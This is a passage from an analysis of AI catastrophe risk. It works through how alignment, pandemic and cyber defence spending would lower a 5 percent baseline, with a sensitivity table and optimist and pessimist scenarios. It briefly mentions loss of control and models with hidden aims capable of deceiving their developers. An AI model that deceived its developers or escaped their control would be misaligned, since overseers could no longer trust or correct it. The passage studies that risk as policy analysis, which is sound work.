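The chance of catastrophe falls by about 18 percent, from 5 percent to 4.1 percent. Pandemic defences contribute as much as alignment, interpretability and testing do, although loss of control is more than twice as large a risk as pandemics, because a government can install vaccines and air filters without persuading any AI developer to use them. With full adoption and no offset, the chance of catastrophe would fall by 34 percent, to 3.3 percent. Incomplete adoption and offset therefore remove almost half of the reduction that the measures could achieve once invented.

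The next table changes one input at a time, from a pessimistic value to an optimistic one.

| Input | Range | Chance of catastrophe afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness against loss of control | 0.05 to 0.8 | 4.4% to 3.5% |
| Adoption of measures against loss of control | 0.2 to 0.9 | 4.3% to 3.8% |
| Offset for loss of control | 0.6 to 0 | 4.3% to 4.0% |
| Effectiveness against pandemics | 0.1 to 0.7 | 4.4% to 3.8% |
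| Effectiveness against cyberattacks | 0.1 to 0.7 | 4.2% to 3.9% |

The effectiveness of spending against loss of control matters most, because loss of control carries the most risk and nobody knows whether the research will succeed. The offset matters least within this range, but if it exceeded 1, that spending would raise the risk.

The result also depends on how much of the risk comes from each route. If loss of control made up 30 percent of it, pandemics 50 percent and cyberattacks 20 percent, the same programme would lower the total by 23 percent. The starting risk changes the absolute reduction but not the percentage reduction, so a starting risk of 1 percent gives a cut of 0.18 percentage points instead of 0.9.

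A programme can easily be worth its cost while barely reducing the risk of catastrophe. By Shulman and Thornley's cautious method, a cut of 0.9 percentage points would be worth almost $6 trillion to Americans, if every catastrophe killed as many people as they assume. Even if the example overstates the effect a hundredfold, the benefit would be worth about $59 billion, though the chance of catastrophe would still be 4.99 percent.

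### If alignment research succeeds, and if it doesn't

An optimist about alignment expects a decisive result that costs almost nothing to use. Suppose a research group finds a training method that removes 90 percent of the risk of loss of control, 95 percent of that protection is in place, and only a tenth of the benefit is offset. If the other two routes are unchanged, total risk falls by 57 percent, to 2.1 percent.

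Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic's classifiers became far cheaper within a year, AI agents can already test alignment methods for little money, and customers will pay for reliable models. But classifiers stop misuse and don't address a model's hidden aims. For a result to be decisive, developers would also have to be convinced that the method works on models capable of deceiving them.

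A pessimist expects no such result before very capable AI arrives, unless developers slow down. On that assumption, effectiveness against loss of control is zero, and the whole programme lowers the risk by 11 percent, to about 4.5 percent. On this view, researchers mainly need time to find and correct their mistakes, and money can't buy much time. Gan's model partly supports this view, because in it slowing capability research becomes more attractive when safety progress depends less on dedicated computing.

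The 18 percent reduction in the worked example could be an average of these two futures, with a 15 percent chance of the optimist's result and an 85 percent chance of the pessimist's. A funder who accepts these odds should expect the alignment research to fail but should still pay for it, because success would cut the total risk by more than half. Pandemic and cyber defences would remove the same half a percentage point of risk in either future.
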